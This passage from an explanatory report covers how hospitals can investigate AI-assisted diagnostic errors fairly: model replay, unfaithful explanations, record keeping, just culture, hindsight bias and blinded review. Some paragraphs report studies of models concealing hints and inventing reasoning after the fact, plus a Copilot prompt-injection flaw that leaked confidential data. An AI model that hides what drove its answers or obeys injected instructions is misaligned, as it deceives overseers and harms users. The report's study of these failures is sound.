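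*NovaFabric* (2026) notes that investigators also use the word "replay" for two things. One is playing back stored outputs, which gives the same result every time and can show what the user saw. The other is running a live model on the stored inputs, which helps estimate how often the model gives a certain answer. That estimate needs many runs, because a model that gives a different answer one time in seven will still give 20 matching answers in a row about 5% of the time.

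The wording of the question matters as well. For *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six language models 150 medical exam questions, ten times each. Depending on the model, answers to the same question agreed 73% to 96% of the time. When the researchers reworded the questions without changing the clinical details, the models kept their original answers 49% to 90% of the time. An investigator who retypes a doctor's question from memory may therefore get a different answer from the one the doctor saw.

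Retyping is especially risky when the investigator knows the outcome. An investigator who knows that the patient had a brain bleed may ask "Could this patient have had a brain bleed?" instead of "What could explain these symptoms?", which gives the model a clue. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, measured how strongly such a clue can affect an answer. Without hints, three commercial models answered 86% to 92% of 100 medical questions correctly. When the researchers added a hint naming the right option, accuracy rose to almost 100%. When the hint named a wrong option, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time.

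Two of the three models almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and the third mentioned it in about half of the wrong-hint cases. The hints were blunt, such as a statement that the correct answer was B, and the models were from 2025, so the figures may not apply when an investigator asks a newer model a subtler question. But an investigator can't rely on the model's explanation to show that the question gave the answer away.

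### Asking the AI for its reasons

Many AI systems can explain their output, but investigators can't rely on the explanation as a record of what led to that output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces the explanation in a separate computation that starts from the answer already given. Nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever led to the answer, so the explanation may be a plausible story built from the answer alone.

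Explanations requested after the outcome are the weakest evidence of what someone knew at the time. In the small case study *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the models to explain their choices. The model with the lowest accuracy and the highest average confidence mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. This diagnosis sounds perceptive and may be correct, but it doesn't show that the model's judgement was good.

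Reasoning that a model writes before its answer may not show how it reached that answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that researchers could often predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes wrote false premises to support the new answer.

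Other researchers test whether a model's written reasons affect its answer by removing them. Bolla and colleagues had each model name the clinical facts behind its answer, then deleted those facts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test and found that about 10% of reasoning steps mattered.

These percentages probably make the explanations look worse than they are. If a patient has five signs of a disease, deleting one shouldn't change a good doctor's diagnosis either. This could also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that cited facts mattered less when the answer was correct. Chance can make the explanations look better, because a model that gives varying answers will sometimes change its answer after a deletion that didn't cause the change. The test is therefore better at raising doubts about an explanation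 than at measuring how much of it is true.

How much the written reasoning affects the answer also depends on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted an error in a model's reasoning and had the model continue from there. One small model followed the error to a wrong answer on 7.5% of high-school psychology questions and 53.7% of questions about global facts, which were harder for it. Written reasoning can therefore affect an answer, at least on hard questions, but this doesn't show that it describes everything that influenced the answer.

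Investigators may also see more than the user did. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 publicly downloadable models that write a long "thinking" text before answering. Many products hide this text. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A rougher keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. To find out what went wrong with an AI, investigators should therefore get the thinking text if they can, although Gruber and Hilgert note that providers increasingly encrypt it and release only summaries.

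A reviewer judging the user should set aside any text the user couldn't see. If the hidden text mentioned a doubt but the screen showed a firm recommendation, the user had only the recommendation to go on. Conversely, if an AI told a radiologist that a bright spot was probably calcium, that explanation is good evidence of what the radiologist had been led to believe, even if it had nothing to do with how the AI reached its result.

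### What the hospital should keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of an incident into three groups and sets out which records investigators need for each. The framework is for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers, but much of it applies to simpler systems.

| Kind of cause | Examples | Records that help to identify it |
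|---|---|---|
| System factors | Poor training data, a flawed training method, bad standing instructions from the developer, faults in the code around the model | The standing instructions, logs from the surrounding code, technical documentation, a history of changes |
| Contextual factors | An unclear task, a broken tool, false or malicious information | The user's requests, outside material that the model received, the versions, condition and errors of its tools |
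| Cognitive errors | The AI overlooks something, misunderstands it, makes a poor choice or carries out a good choice badly | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

The records in the last row also help with the other two groups, as do timestamps and the system's exact version and settings. Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. They couldn't tell from public information whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. They would need the activity logs and the model's written reasoning to investigate further.

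The "cognitive errors" in this framework are the AI's, and it has no matching category for the person who used the AI's output. In the brain scan case, the AI was right, so an investigator could examine all three groups and learn almost nothing about why the radiologist dismissed the flag. The hospital also needs a record of the information the radiologist had at the time.

The record starts with the AI's output exactly as the person saw it, preferably as a saved image of the screen. A database may hold a score of 0.62 when the radiologist saw only the word "suspected" or a small grey mark in a corner. If the screen showed a confidence score, the hospital should also keep any explanation of what the score meant. It should keep the software's version number and the threshold for raising a flag too, since a lower threshold produces more false alarms and makes each flag less informative.

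The radiologist's own first judgement is harder to capture. The double read that mock jurors favoured would record it if the software saved the radiologist's first opinion before showing the AI's flag. With a single read, the hospital can't recover that first opinion later.

The file should also record working conditions. A radiologist with 14 scans waiting at the end of a night shift, while a team waits to give t-PA, is in a different position from one with an empty queue. The file should include the instructions in force that night, such as any rule about second reads, and the training the radiologist had received. Sidhu and colleagues would also keep records of changes to the system after its introduction, its documented safeguards and the ways to raise a concern.

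Whether a radiologist's decision was reasonable can depend on the error rates the hospital had given them. Suppose the training slides had said that the AI wrongly flags 1% of scans without a bleed, instead of the true 10% used earlier. A radiologist who believed the slides should have put the chance of a bleed at about 9% instead of 1%, and asked for a second read even if the harm of a missed bleed was only 50 times the cost of that read. But a radiologist who had dismissed 19 flags in 200 scans had good reason to doubt the slides. Reviewers therefore need both the slides and the record of that week's flags. The tool's error rate measured after the incident can't replace either.

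Some of this evidence disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds from most to least perishable. The first two are the model's working memory and the exact text or data it received, and both are usually lost when the request ends unless the software saves them. Logs come in the middle, and the trained model and its training data last longest. The developer usually holds the durable evidence, so a hospital often can't get the records that would best explain the AI's behaviour. The ranking comes from a position paper, and nobody has tested the paper's workflow across a set of real investigations.

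The law covers part of the list. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and sets rules for keeping those logs, though its obligations take effect in stages. Logs of what a system did don't include the radiologist's first opinion, the length of the queue or the training slides, so a hospital could have complete system logs and still be unable to say what the radiologist knew.

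### What the records cost

Complete logs contain patients' medical details and whatever staff typed into the system. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and giving investigators the rest on request. Redaction offers limited protection. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers have recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise.

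Deleting logs early protects privacy but can destroy evidence before anybody knows it matters. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that some customers could arrange for no storage. They recommend a standard storage period that developers can extend for an investigation, and longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious. For medical images, the likely delay before a mistake comes to light is another reason to keep logs longer. A missed brain bleed usually becomes apparent within days, but a missed cancer may take a year or more.

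Software that logs how long each radiologist spends on each image would help an investigator, but a manager could also use the log to rank radiologists by speed. Radiologists who expect this may leave images open while doing something else, which makes the log less reliable as evidence. A hospital can reduce the problem by barring managers from using the log to assess performance, if staff believe the hospital will keep the rule after a serious case.

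Written reasons can have a similar problem. If the hospital requires a note for every dismissed flag, the radiologist must write about 19 a week, and many will probably be the same pasted sentence about calcium. The record then no longer helps reviewers tell careful radiologists from careless ones.

Fear of a lawsuit makes this worse. A fair reviewer would learn most from a note like "faint bright area, probably calcium, not certain", which shows that the radiologist noticed the flag, considered it and had a reason to dismiss it. But a patient's lawyer could quote "not certain" in court, so a cautious radiologist will leave those words out. Asking for fewer notes, perhaps only when the AI is very confident, would save time and might make each one more thoughtful, but radiologists would still have an incentive to sound more certain than they were.

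## What do just-culture investigations do, and where does outcome bias return?

Once investigators know what information the radiologist had, they must decide how to respond. Many hospitals and airlines follow a just culture, an approach that does not punish honest error, holds people accountable for reckless conduct, and looks for causes in the system. Investigators should therefore judge what people did regardless of the outcome. But they usually know the outcome, and this can affect which cases they pick, how they judge them and how they word their findings.

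### From Reason to Dekker

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) argued that organisations depend on staff to report their own mistakes, and that staff who expect punishment won't do it. But he rejected a "no-blame" culture, because a few unsafe acts, such as sabotage or drug use at work, deserve sanctions, and other staff would see an amnesty for them as unjust. In a just culture, people trust that they can report safely but also know where the limits are. Reason's *Human error* (2000) defined such a culture by its shared understanding of which acts are blameless and which are not.

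*Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (Marx, 2001), a primer for hospital executives, separates human error, negligence (missing a risk one should have noticed), recklessness (knowingly ignoring a serious risk) and deliberate rule-breaking. In one example, a hospital worker taking blood breaks a rule by labeling the tubes at the nurses' station so that she can quickly turn the lights off for an annoyed patient. She labels a stranger's tube by mistake, and the patient has a bad reaction to a transfusion. In another, a blood-bank technologist who dislikes her supervisor skips a required second check and forges a colleague's initials. The blood is correct and nobody is hurt, but Marx treats the technologist as far more culpable than the first worker.

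Marx contrasts this with a points scheme for medication errors at Parkland Hospital in Dallas. The type of error, the route and the class of drug together added between 4 and 17 points. A patient's death added 70 points, and an error that caused no harm added 5. A single fatal error scored at least 74, and any score above 55 exposed the nurse to dismissal. The highest score for a harmless error was 22, which led to a written warning.

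Many later versions of just culture replace negligence with at-risk behaviour, or skipping a safeguard because the risk has come to seem small. Managers support people who make errors, coach people who take risks without seeing them, and discipline the reckless. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, adds in *The differences between human error at risk behavior and reckless behavior* that even counselling is the wrong response to a plain error, and that hospitals should redesign the work instead.

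Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects to drawing a line between negligent and acceptable conduct. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter of the book *Just Culture*, Dekker imagines a prosecutor who promises that staff have nothing to fear if they have done nothing wrong, and who claims to know negligence on sight. Dekker asks, "But does he? Does anybody?" He argues that words like "negligent" are labels somebody applies, usually somebody with power over the person under review, rather than facts that investigators can find in the file.

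### Categories, peers and what made sense

The categories might apply to the brain scan as follows. A radiologist who means to click "refer" but clicks "dismiss" has made an error. One who no longer opens flagged images properly, because the flags always seem to mark calcium, is taking a risk without seeing it. One who knows that the patient takes blood thinners but dismisses the flag unread to get home early is reckless.

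Real cases are harder to sort. Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, showed short animated videos of care going wrong to 449 people in Spain, mostly health professionals but also journalists, patient representatives and others. Participants classified each act as honest error, at-risk behaviour or recklessness. Their answers matched the consensus the researchers had reached beforehand 48.4% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. Agreement was highest for reckless acts (67.4%) and lowest for at-risk ones (46.0%). Because the researchers deliberately chose borderline acts and had only their own consensus to compare against, the result shows how much people disagree, not how often they are wrong. Even so, disagreement of this kind means that whether an employee keeps their job could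 depend on which colleague classifies the act.

The substitution test should make the sorting less personal. In *Establish a just culture to improve patient safety*, a page by the American medical group Envision, the reviewer asks whether "any equivalently trained employee" would have done the same. If so, the problem probably lies in the working conditions, and replacing the person won't fix it.

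Whether a peer would have done the same depends heavily on what "the same" means. Suppose 20 equally good radiologists each miss a random 5% of bleeds. For any bleed that one of them misses, about 18 of the other 19 would have seen it. If the reviewer asks whether a peer would have missed this bleed, the answer is nearly always no, so radiologists fail the test even though they are as good as their peers. It would be fairer to ask whether a peer who had looked and seen nothing would have dismissed the AI's flag without a second read.

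The result of a peer comparison also depends on how many peers would have to make the same choice. Reason reports that British Airways promised to discipline employees only for risks that "no reasonably prudent employee" with the same training would have taken. If 30% of careful radiologists would have dismissed the flag, the radiologist passes that test but fails one based on what most peers would do. The two tests could give different results in many AI-assisted cases, since the radiologists who checked scans for lung clots differed widely in how often they rejected the software's findings.

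Investigators also assume that what people did made sense to them at the time, and try to find out why, a rule Dekker in particular has promoted. In the running example, they might find that the radiologist had dismissed 19 flags that week and heard nothing more about any of them. The rule is good for learning, but it can't settle culpability, because reckless conduct usually makes sense to the person too, as forging the initials did to the technologist.

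### Two system methods on one brain scan

The categories and tests are about the person. To examine the system, England's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework uses the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS), which began at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Investigators first describe the working conditions under six headings. The details here are invented.

| Part of the work system | What investigators might find |
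|---|---|
| People | A tired radiologist at the end of a night shift, and a patient who can't describe the symptoms |
| Tasks | Reading the scan within minutes, while a team waits to give t-PA |
| Tools and technology | Software that flags 10% of clear scans and shows every flag the same way |
| Organisation | No rule about second reads, and training slides that understate the false alarms |
| Physical environment | A shared reading room where the phone keeps ringing |
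| External environment | A regulator that approved the software on condition that a clinician checks its output |

Investigators then work out how these conditions combined, which usually matters more than any one of them. Flags that are usually wrong and a long queue each do little damage alone, but can do much more together. Next, they compare the night in question with how the department normally works, ideally by watching it. They then look at the results for patients, staff and the hospital, and ask how people have already adapted, for example by clicking flags away in batches. They choose what to change only after these steps.

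Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which focuses more on who controls what. It suits cases where nothing obviously broke. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), an MIT paper on system safety, points out that accidents can happen when components interact unsafely, even if they all work as intended. In the brain scan case, the software did what its makers intended.

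Investigators using CAST begin by naming the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it. Here the hazard is giving t-PA to a bleeding patient, and the constraint is that nobody gives the drug while evidence of a bleed is unresolved. They draw up a timeline and, beside the events, write questions such as "Why did nobody ask for a second read?" instead of causes.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who can direct whom and what information comes back. The regulator is above the vendor and the hospital. Within the hospital, managers are above the radiology department, and the department is above the radiologist, whose report determines what the stroke team does.

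Then they take each part of the diagram and ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and what the people there believed. The radiologist believed the flags were nearly always false. The head of department thought false alarms were harmless because a radiologist would catch them. The vendor expected a clinician to catch the software's mistakes, but the hospital had bought the software to catch the clinicians' mistakes.

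After that, investigators look for weaknesses in the whole structure. They might find that nobody tells radiologists which dismissed flags turned out to be real, or that the vendor lowered the threshold for flags in the spring and the department never heard about it. Finally, they write recommendations, such as sending every radiologist the follow-up results for the flags they dismissed. They give each recommendation an owner and plan a check on whether it worked.

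SEIPS is easier for a ward team to learn, and it shows well what the shift was like. CAST takes more work, but its diagram includes the vendor and the regulator from the start, so investigators are less likely to look only at the hospital. Neither method produces a verdict on the radiologist, so a hospital that wants one has to reach it separately.

Hindsight can still affect both. Every department has tired staff, ringing phones and imperfect training slides, and investigators who know about the bleed can easily present these as causes of the error. To guard against this, they can check whether the same conditions were present on nights when the radiologist rightly dismissed a flag. If so, the conditions may still be worth fixing, but they don't explain why the radiologist wrongly dismissed this one.

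### Blameless post-mortems

Software firms review outages with a simpler method, the blameless post-mortem, which Google and Etsy helped popularize. The engineers involved write a timeline, estimate the damage, list what contributed to the outage and assign repairs, and the firm circulates the document to other teams. The engineers assume that everybody acted in good faith on the information they had. John Allspaw, who described the practice at Etsy in 2012, borrowed directly from Dekker.

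Nobody sorts people into categories here. The engineer who typed the wrong command can describe exactly what happened, and the fix is usually technical. In the running example, the software might block a "no bleed" report from going to the stroke team while a flag is unresolved, unless a second radiologist has looked at the scan.

Blameless post-mortems suit software partly because engineers can often undo the damage and reproduce the fault, and usually nobody has been hurt. A hospital can't reverse a patient's brain damage, and the family will want to know whether someone was careless. Outcomes also affect which decisions get reviewed. Firms commonly set triggers in advance, such as lost data or a certain length of downtime, so a reckless change that happens to break nothing may get no review.

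### Where the outcome gets back in

Hospitals choose cases in much the same way. In *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues (2025) held interviews and focus groups with 110 people, nearly all of them involved in incident reviews in Australia. Participants said that staff give each incident a harm score, which largely determines how thorough the review is. In some places, policy requires a full review of the most harmful incidents even when there may be little to learn. These are a small share of incidents but take up most of the resources, while less harmful incidents and near misses may get a quick review or none.

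Lea and colleagues ran a vignette experiment on hospital incidents that kept the events fixed and varied only the harm. They argue that the opportunity to learn was the same in every version, and that laws requiring investigations only after serious harm end up "legitimising outcome bias in health policy". These laws have some merit, because families of the dead need answers and hospitals can't investigate everything. But a department that investigates only harmful dismissals of AI flags won't find out whether they differed from the harmless ones.

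The same experiment is the best available evidence on whether severity changes the verdict. The 212 participants read about a fall, a problem with an X-ray and a wrong dose, together with the findings of an investigation that had already listed the contributing factors. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the staff's responsibility at 2.99 when there was little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. That is a small shift. The recommendations they chose changed more:

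| Group | Chose a punitive recommendation after little or no harm | Chose one after a death |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public (100) | 25% | 34% |
| Healthcare staff (71) | 12.7% | 25.4% |
| Patient-safety experts (41) | 14.6% | 24.4% |

The experts held staff less responsible overall than the public did, but they too became more punitive after a death. With only 41 experts, the rise was from six people to ten, which could be chance. Participants in every condition also rated the incidents as highly avoidable, at about 4 out of 5. Lea and colleagues suspect hindsight bias, since all the participants knew that something had gone wrong, but the study had no comparison group that didn't know.

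These participants rated responsibility and picked recommendations, but did not use just-culture categories. Lorenzo and colleagues did use the categories, but left out fatal outcomes so that the severity of the harm would not distort the judgements. There still seems to be no experiment in which reviewers sort the same act into error, at-risk behaviour or recklessness after different outcomes. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care*, a 2025 paper on just culture, lists outcome bias among the obstacles to using the approach, along with disagreement between professions over what counts as acceptable.

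Outcome bias can also enter an AI investigation through the phrase "failed to check the AI". In the Spanish study, one video showed a nursing assistant preparing the wrong medication and another person giving it to the wrong resident. Most participants (55.9%) called the preparation an honest error, but 72.9% classed giving it to the wrong resident as at-risk behaviour, and their comments stressed the checks that staff had left out. Someone who reads that a radiologist "failed to check" is likely to reason the same way and not consider honest error.

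Yet the phrase can describe different kinds of conduct. The radiologist may have skipped a specific check that the hospital required, or may have checked carefully and still been wrong. Or nobody may have required any further check, and the reviewer has thought of one that would have caught the bleed. Only skipping a required check is clearly an omitted safeguard. The third case is the most prone to hindsight, because somebody could always have done one more check, and after the harm it's easy to say which. Reviewers can avoid the problem by writing down which check they mean, who, if anyone, required it, and how long it would take staff to do it for every output.

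This will matter more as hospitals start to record their use of AI. Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List* (2026) reports that ECRI wants staff to document when they used AI in a diagnosis and how it affected them. ECRI also wants hospitals to foster a just culture so that staff speak up about problems with AI. The records will help reviewers who are fair, but they will also make it easier for careless reviewers to write "failed to check".

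Hospitals may not have enough investigators who can tell the difference. In a survey by Bierbaum and colleagues, 95% of respondents agreed that reviews are a valuable use of resources, but only 51% thought investigators had the right knowledge and skills. Two-thirds agreed that clinicians aren't unfairly blamed for errors. Participants in the accompanying interviews were less positive, describing limited experience with human factors (the study of how working conditions affect what people do) and a habit of blame that persisted in some hospitals. One said that a typical panel includes someone whose expertise is needed but who arrives thinking, "This is just because Susie made that mistake".

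Most survey respondents worked in quality, safety or governance roles, so they were partly assessing their own work. This makes the 51% more striking, since people tend to be generous about their own profession. The study measured opinions, not the quality of actual reviews.

### Two reviews of the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. She could override the car at any moment, so this was a kind of AI-assisted decision, but unlike the radiologist, she got no warning. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the car hit her.

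*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. By law and regulation, the NTSB doesn't assign fault. The purpose of the criminal case, described in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), was to assign it.

| | Safety investigation | Criminal case |
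|---|---|---|
| The operator | Her distraction by her phone was the "probable cause" | Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Uber | Its poor safety culture contributed to the crash | Prosecutors declined to charge the company |
| Result | Recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and an association of state vehicle agencies | Three years of supervised probation for the operator |

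Investigators found a lot to criticise at Uber. The software made no allowance for pedestrians away from a crossing, although test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and Uber trained its operators to prepare for jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing midblock. To avoid false alarms, engineers had made the software wait one second before braking hard in an emergency. They had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because they feared it would interfere with their radar. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

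The NTSB also explained the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. The more reliable a machine is, the worse people monitor it. The operator, Vasquez, had completed the same trip 73 times without a crash.

The criminal court dealt with Vasquez alone. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had left her without a second employee, it was "not a question of if but when". The authorities said she was streaming a television show, while the defence argued that she was reading work messages on a company phone as the show played on another. Houck adds in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, while Vasquez was charged two and a half years after the crash.

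The operator's conduct looks bad by any just-culture test. She knew that the rules banned phones, and she spent about a third of the trip looking down, so this wasn't an honest error punished because of its result. But the result decided whether anybody reacted. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Nobody was crossing, and nothing happened to her. If a supervisor had watched a recording of one of her earlier trips, she might have got a warning or lost her job, and Herzberg might be alive. Footage of other operators would also have allowed a real substitution test, based on how often they looked away.

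The safety report also shows some hindsight. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, wrote in an attached statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", apart from its exact time and place. This is mostly fair to Uber, because researchers had documented automation complacency long before 2018 and the company knew that pedestrians might cross midblock. But some of the other evidence came after the crash, including a British test that recreated it with a dummy and showed that the Volvo's own braking would have avoided it or greatly slowed the car. Reviewers can't expect Uber to have known that result, though the company did know that it was switching off a system meant to brake for pedestrians.

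The agency also ranked the person nearest the crash first among the causes. It called the operator's distraction the probable cause and Uber's failures contributing factors, even though it addressed every recommendation to an organisation. People who know only the one-line finding would think the two reviews agreed.

### Does blame-free review let organisations off?

Critics worry that reviewers who stop blaming individuals end up holding nobody responsible. In the running example, a hospital could conclude that "the system" missed the bleed without obliging anyone to act. The vendor's engineers don't work for the hospital and may never have to answer a question. The executives who commission the review also approve its findings. Participants in Bierbaum and colleagues' study said executives often softened recommendations that cost money or might embarrass the organisation. Reviewers learned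 to expect this and stopped proposing such changes, which the paper calls learned powerlessness. In some places, legal privilege also limits who can see the findings.

Others make the opposite objection, that individuals get off too lightly. In AHRQ PSNet's *Conversation with David Marx, JD*, an interview on an American government patient-safety website, Marx recalls that early campaigners concentrated on getting people to report, though individuals' choices had also contributed to what went wrong. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in 2009 that once a hospital has made a proven safety rule, such as washing hands, easy to follow, it should penalise doctors who keep ignoring it.

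Tempe counts against part of the critics' case. The safety agency, which assigns no blame, produced the detailed account of Uber's failings, while the criminal prosecution convicted only Vasquez, the lowest-ranking person involved and a clear example of a moral crumple zone. So blaming people doesn't reliably hold organisations to account either. But the agency could only recommend changes, and its one recommendation to Uber was to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety risks. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nearly a year before the agency's report, it had already put a second operator back in the car and left the Volvo's braking switched on. It made those changes after a death, a settlement and the loss of its permission to test in Arizona, so we can't tell from this case whether a blame-free report alone would have led to them.

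Marx proposes separating punishment from compensation, since victims don't have to be paid through a disciplinary system. In New Zealand, a public scheme compensates injured patients, and criminal law deals with reckless professionals. Patients there don't need to prove that a particular doctor was at fault, which should make it easier for everyone to be open about what happened. But a negligent vendor may face little financial pressure under this arrangement unless the scheme or a regulator can recover the cost.

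In Dekker's restorative alternative, people ask who was hurt, what they need, and who is obliged to meet that need, rather than which rule somebody broke and what punishment they deserve. After the missed bleed, the patient needs care, money and a truthful explanation. The radiologist may need support, and may owe the family an account of that night. The hospital owes its staff feedback on dismissed flags, and the vendor owes the hospital accurate error rates. Dekker sees this as more demanding than punishment, because a person can serve a suspension without explaining anything.

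It also reduces the role of luck in the verdict, because nobody has to use the severity of the harm to decide how guilty the radiologist was. The severity still properly affects what the injured person needs. The approach requires everyone to take part willingly. Some families want punishment, and Bierbaum and colleagues' participants described hospitals that don't share the review report with families unless they formally request it. A vendor facing a lawsuit has good reason to stay away. A hospital has most leverage before it buys the software, when it can make access to records and participation in reviews a condition of the contract.

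## Which review procedure does the evidence support?

Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for reviewing AI-assisted decisions. Researchers have tested most of the steps separately, nearly always on decisions made without an AI.

Warning reviewers about hindsight is the easiest remedy, but it hardly works. In the flood experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, 57% of the mock jurors who knew about the flood found the city negligent, as did 56% of another group who knew about it and were told to avoid hindsight bias. Fischhoff's students did only slightly better when he told them to ignore the ending. Legal training doesn't solve the problem either. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a study in which judges who knew that harm had occurred thought it more foreseeable and found negligence more often. Gordon's survey of possible remedies,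 *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (2014), compares the bias to an optical illusion, which doesn't go away when people learn that it is one.

Reviewers therefore need a procedure that controls what they know at each stage and makes them commit to answers in writing. One coordinator has to know how the case ended to prepare the file, and takes no part in the verdict.

### Write down the standard

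The hospital needs a written standard for the decision before anyone opens the file. For the brain scan, the standard should state how many times worse a missed bleed is than a second read, which checks the hospital required, and which error rates it had given its radiologists. If no rule was in force that night, people who have never heard of the case should set the standard.

The best support for this step is *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Participants judged someone who meant to be fair but whose choice turned out badly, someone selfish whose choice turned out well, or both. Those who judged both were especially swayed by the results, but drawing their attention to the intentions before they learned the results helped them overcome the bias. A written standard should also direct attention to the conduct first. But the study tested attention to intentions,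 which aren't the same as the quality of a decision, and nobody doubts that the radiologist meant well.

One author of that paper, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations of falsified data in other papers. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data for each study, the other three authors say that Gino did not collect the data for this one.

The choice of standard can decide the verdict. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that assigns responsibility when a group of AI agents causes an accident. With the facts held constant, changing the standard of duty changed the finding on who was culpable in 69.8% of cases. If people are equally sensitive to the standard, a reviewer who chooses it after hearing about the brain damage could often pick one that supports the verdict that feels right.

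### Judge the file without its ending

Blinded review, in which reviewers don't know how the case ended, has the most direct evidence of any step, because any experiment with a group that wasn't told the outcome has in effect tested it. In Plaum and colleagues' abdominal pain case, doctors who weren't told the outcome were almost twice as likely to judge the care acceptable as doctors who knew the patient had done badly.

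In 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues tested whether background information changes fingerprint examiners' judgments. They gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, and falsely said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. Four of the five no longer called it a match. The study was tiny, and the examiners were told about a supposed mistake rather than an injury, but an incident reviewer gets a similar hint when the file opens with "missed bleed".

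Gordon describes a blinded test used to train Israeli intelligence officers. Cadets estimate the likelihood of an attack from items very similar to those available before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, with enough details changed to hide where they came from. Year after year, they fail to predict the war, which Israelis commonly remember as a gross intelligence failure. Gordon heard this from former members of the intelligence corps and gives no figures. Still, the test is a good model for a review because it checks whether an event was foreseeable by giving the same evidence to people who don't know what happened.

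Blinding may also make an expert more convincing in court. Robertson and Yokum (2012) showed 275 mock jurors a staged malpractice trial. An expert who didn't know which side had asked for the opinion roughly doubled that side's odds of winning. But such experts can still know what happened to the patient, so the experiment doesn't show that this kind of blinding removes hindsight bias.

Leaving out the right answer need not make a review less accurate. Du and Chen had a team of AI agents solve school maths problems, then compared ways of dividing responsibility for wrong answers. Their system had an average error of 0.159 when it never saw the correct answer and 0.170 when it did. A language model acting as judge had an error of 0.589. The two versions of the system differed mainly when an agent had followed every rule and still got the answer wrong. In those cases, the version that saw the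 answer found fault. The result follows partly from Du and Chen's definition, under which an agent that broke no duty is not culpable. Reviewers who accept that definition for people have the same reason to review a decision without knowing its outcome.

The blinded file should contain what the radiologist had that night, including the flag as it appeared on the screen and the tool's error rates. It should leave out the scan at first, because most reviewers who look at it will see the bleed and know how the case ended. Instead, the file should state that the radiologist looked at the scan and reported no bleed. Reviewers should use it to judge whether dismissing the flag at that point was reasonable. They can read the scan afterwards.

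### Estimate the chances of several outcomes

For each file, reviewers should write down how likely each explanation was. For the brain scan, the explanations would include a bleed, a harmless calcium deposit and a blurred image.

In 1988, Dawson, Arkes and colleagues studied hindsight bias at clinicopathologic conferences, where doctors discuss a difficult case before hearing the diagnosis. About half of the 160 doctors estimated the chances of five possible diagnoses before the announcement. The others heard the diagnosis first, then gave the estimates they thought they would have made without it. The correct diagnosis was ranked first by 30% of the doctors who answered beforehand and 50% of those who answered afterwards. If reviewers write down an estimate before they learn the outcome, they can compare it with any later impression that they would have known.

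It may also help keep the verdict fair. In ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people, Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń found that harmful outcomes made people think the harm had been more probable, which made them more likely to find negligence. They also tried three ways of reducing the bias, but only some looked promising, according to INCET, an ethics centre at the Jagiellonian University.

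Even a modest shift in the estimate can reverse a verdict. In Fischhoff's experiment, learning an outcome roughly doubled its estimated odds. If a reviewer's odds of a bleed double, dismissing the flag becomes a mistake at a harm-to-cost ratio of about 53 instead of about 104. Gordon similarly points out that the average effect across the research is small but can still change many decisions that depend on a threshold.

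Reviewers should give their estimates as counts, such as "10 out of 1,000 patients like this one". Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people reason better about base rates when they see counts instead of percentages.

### Mix in cases that ended well

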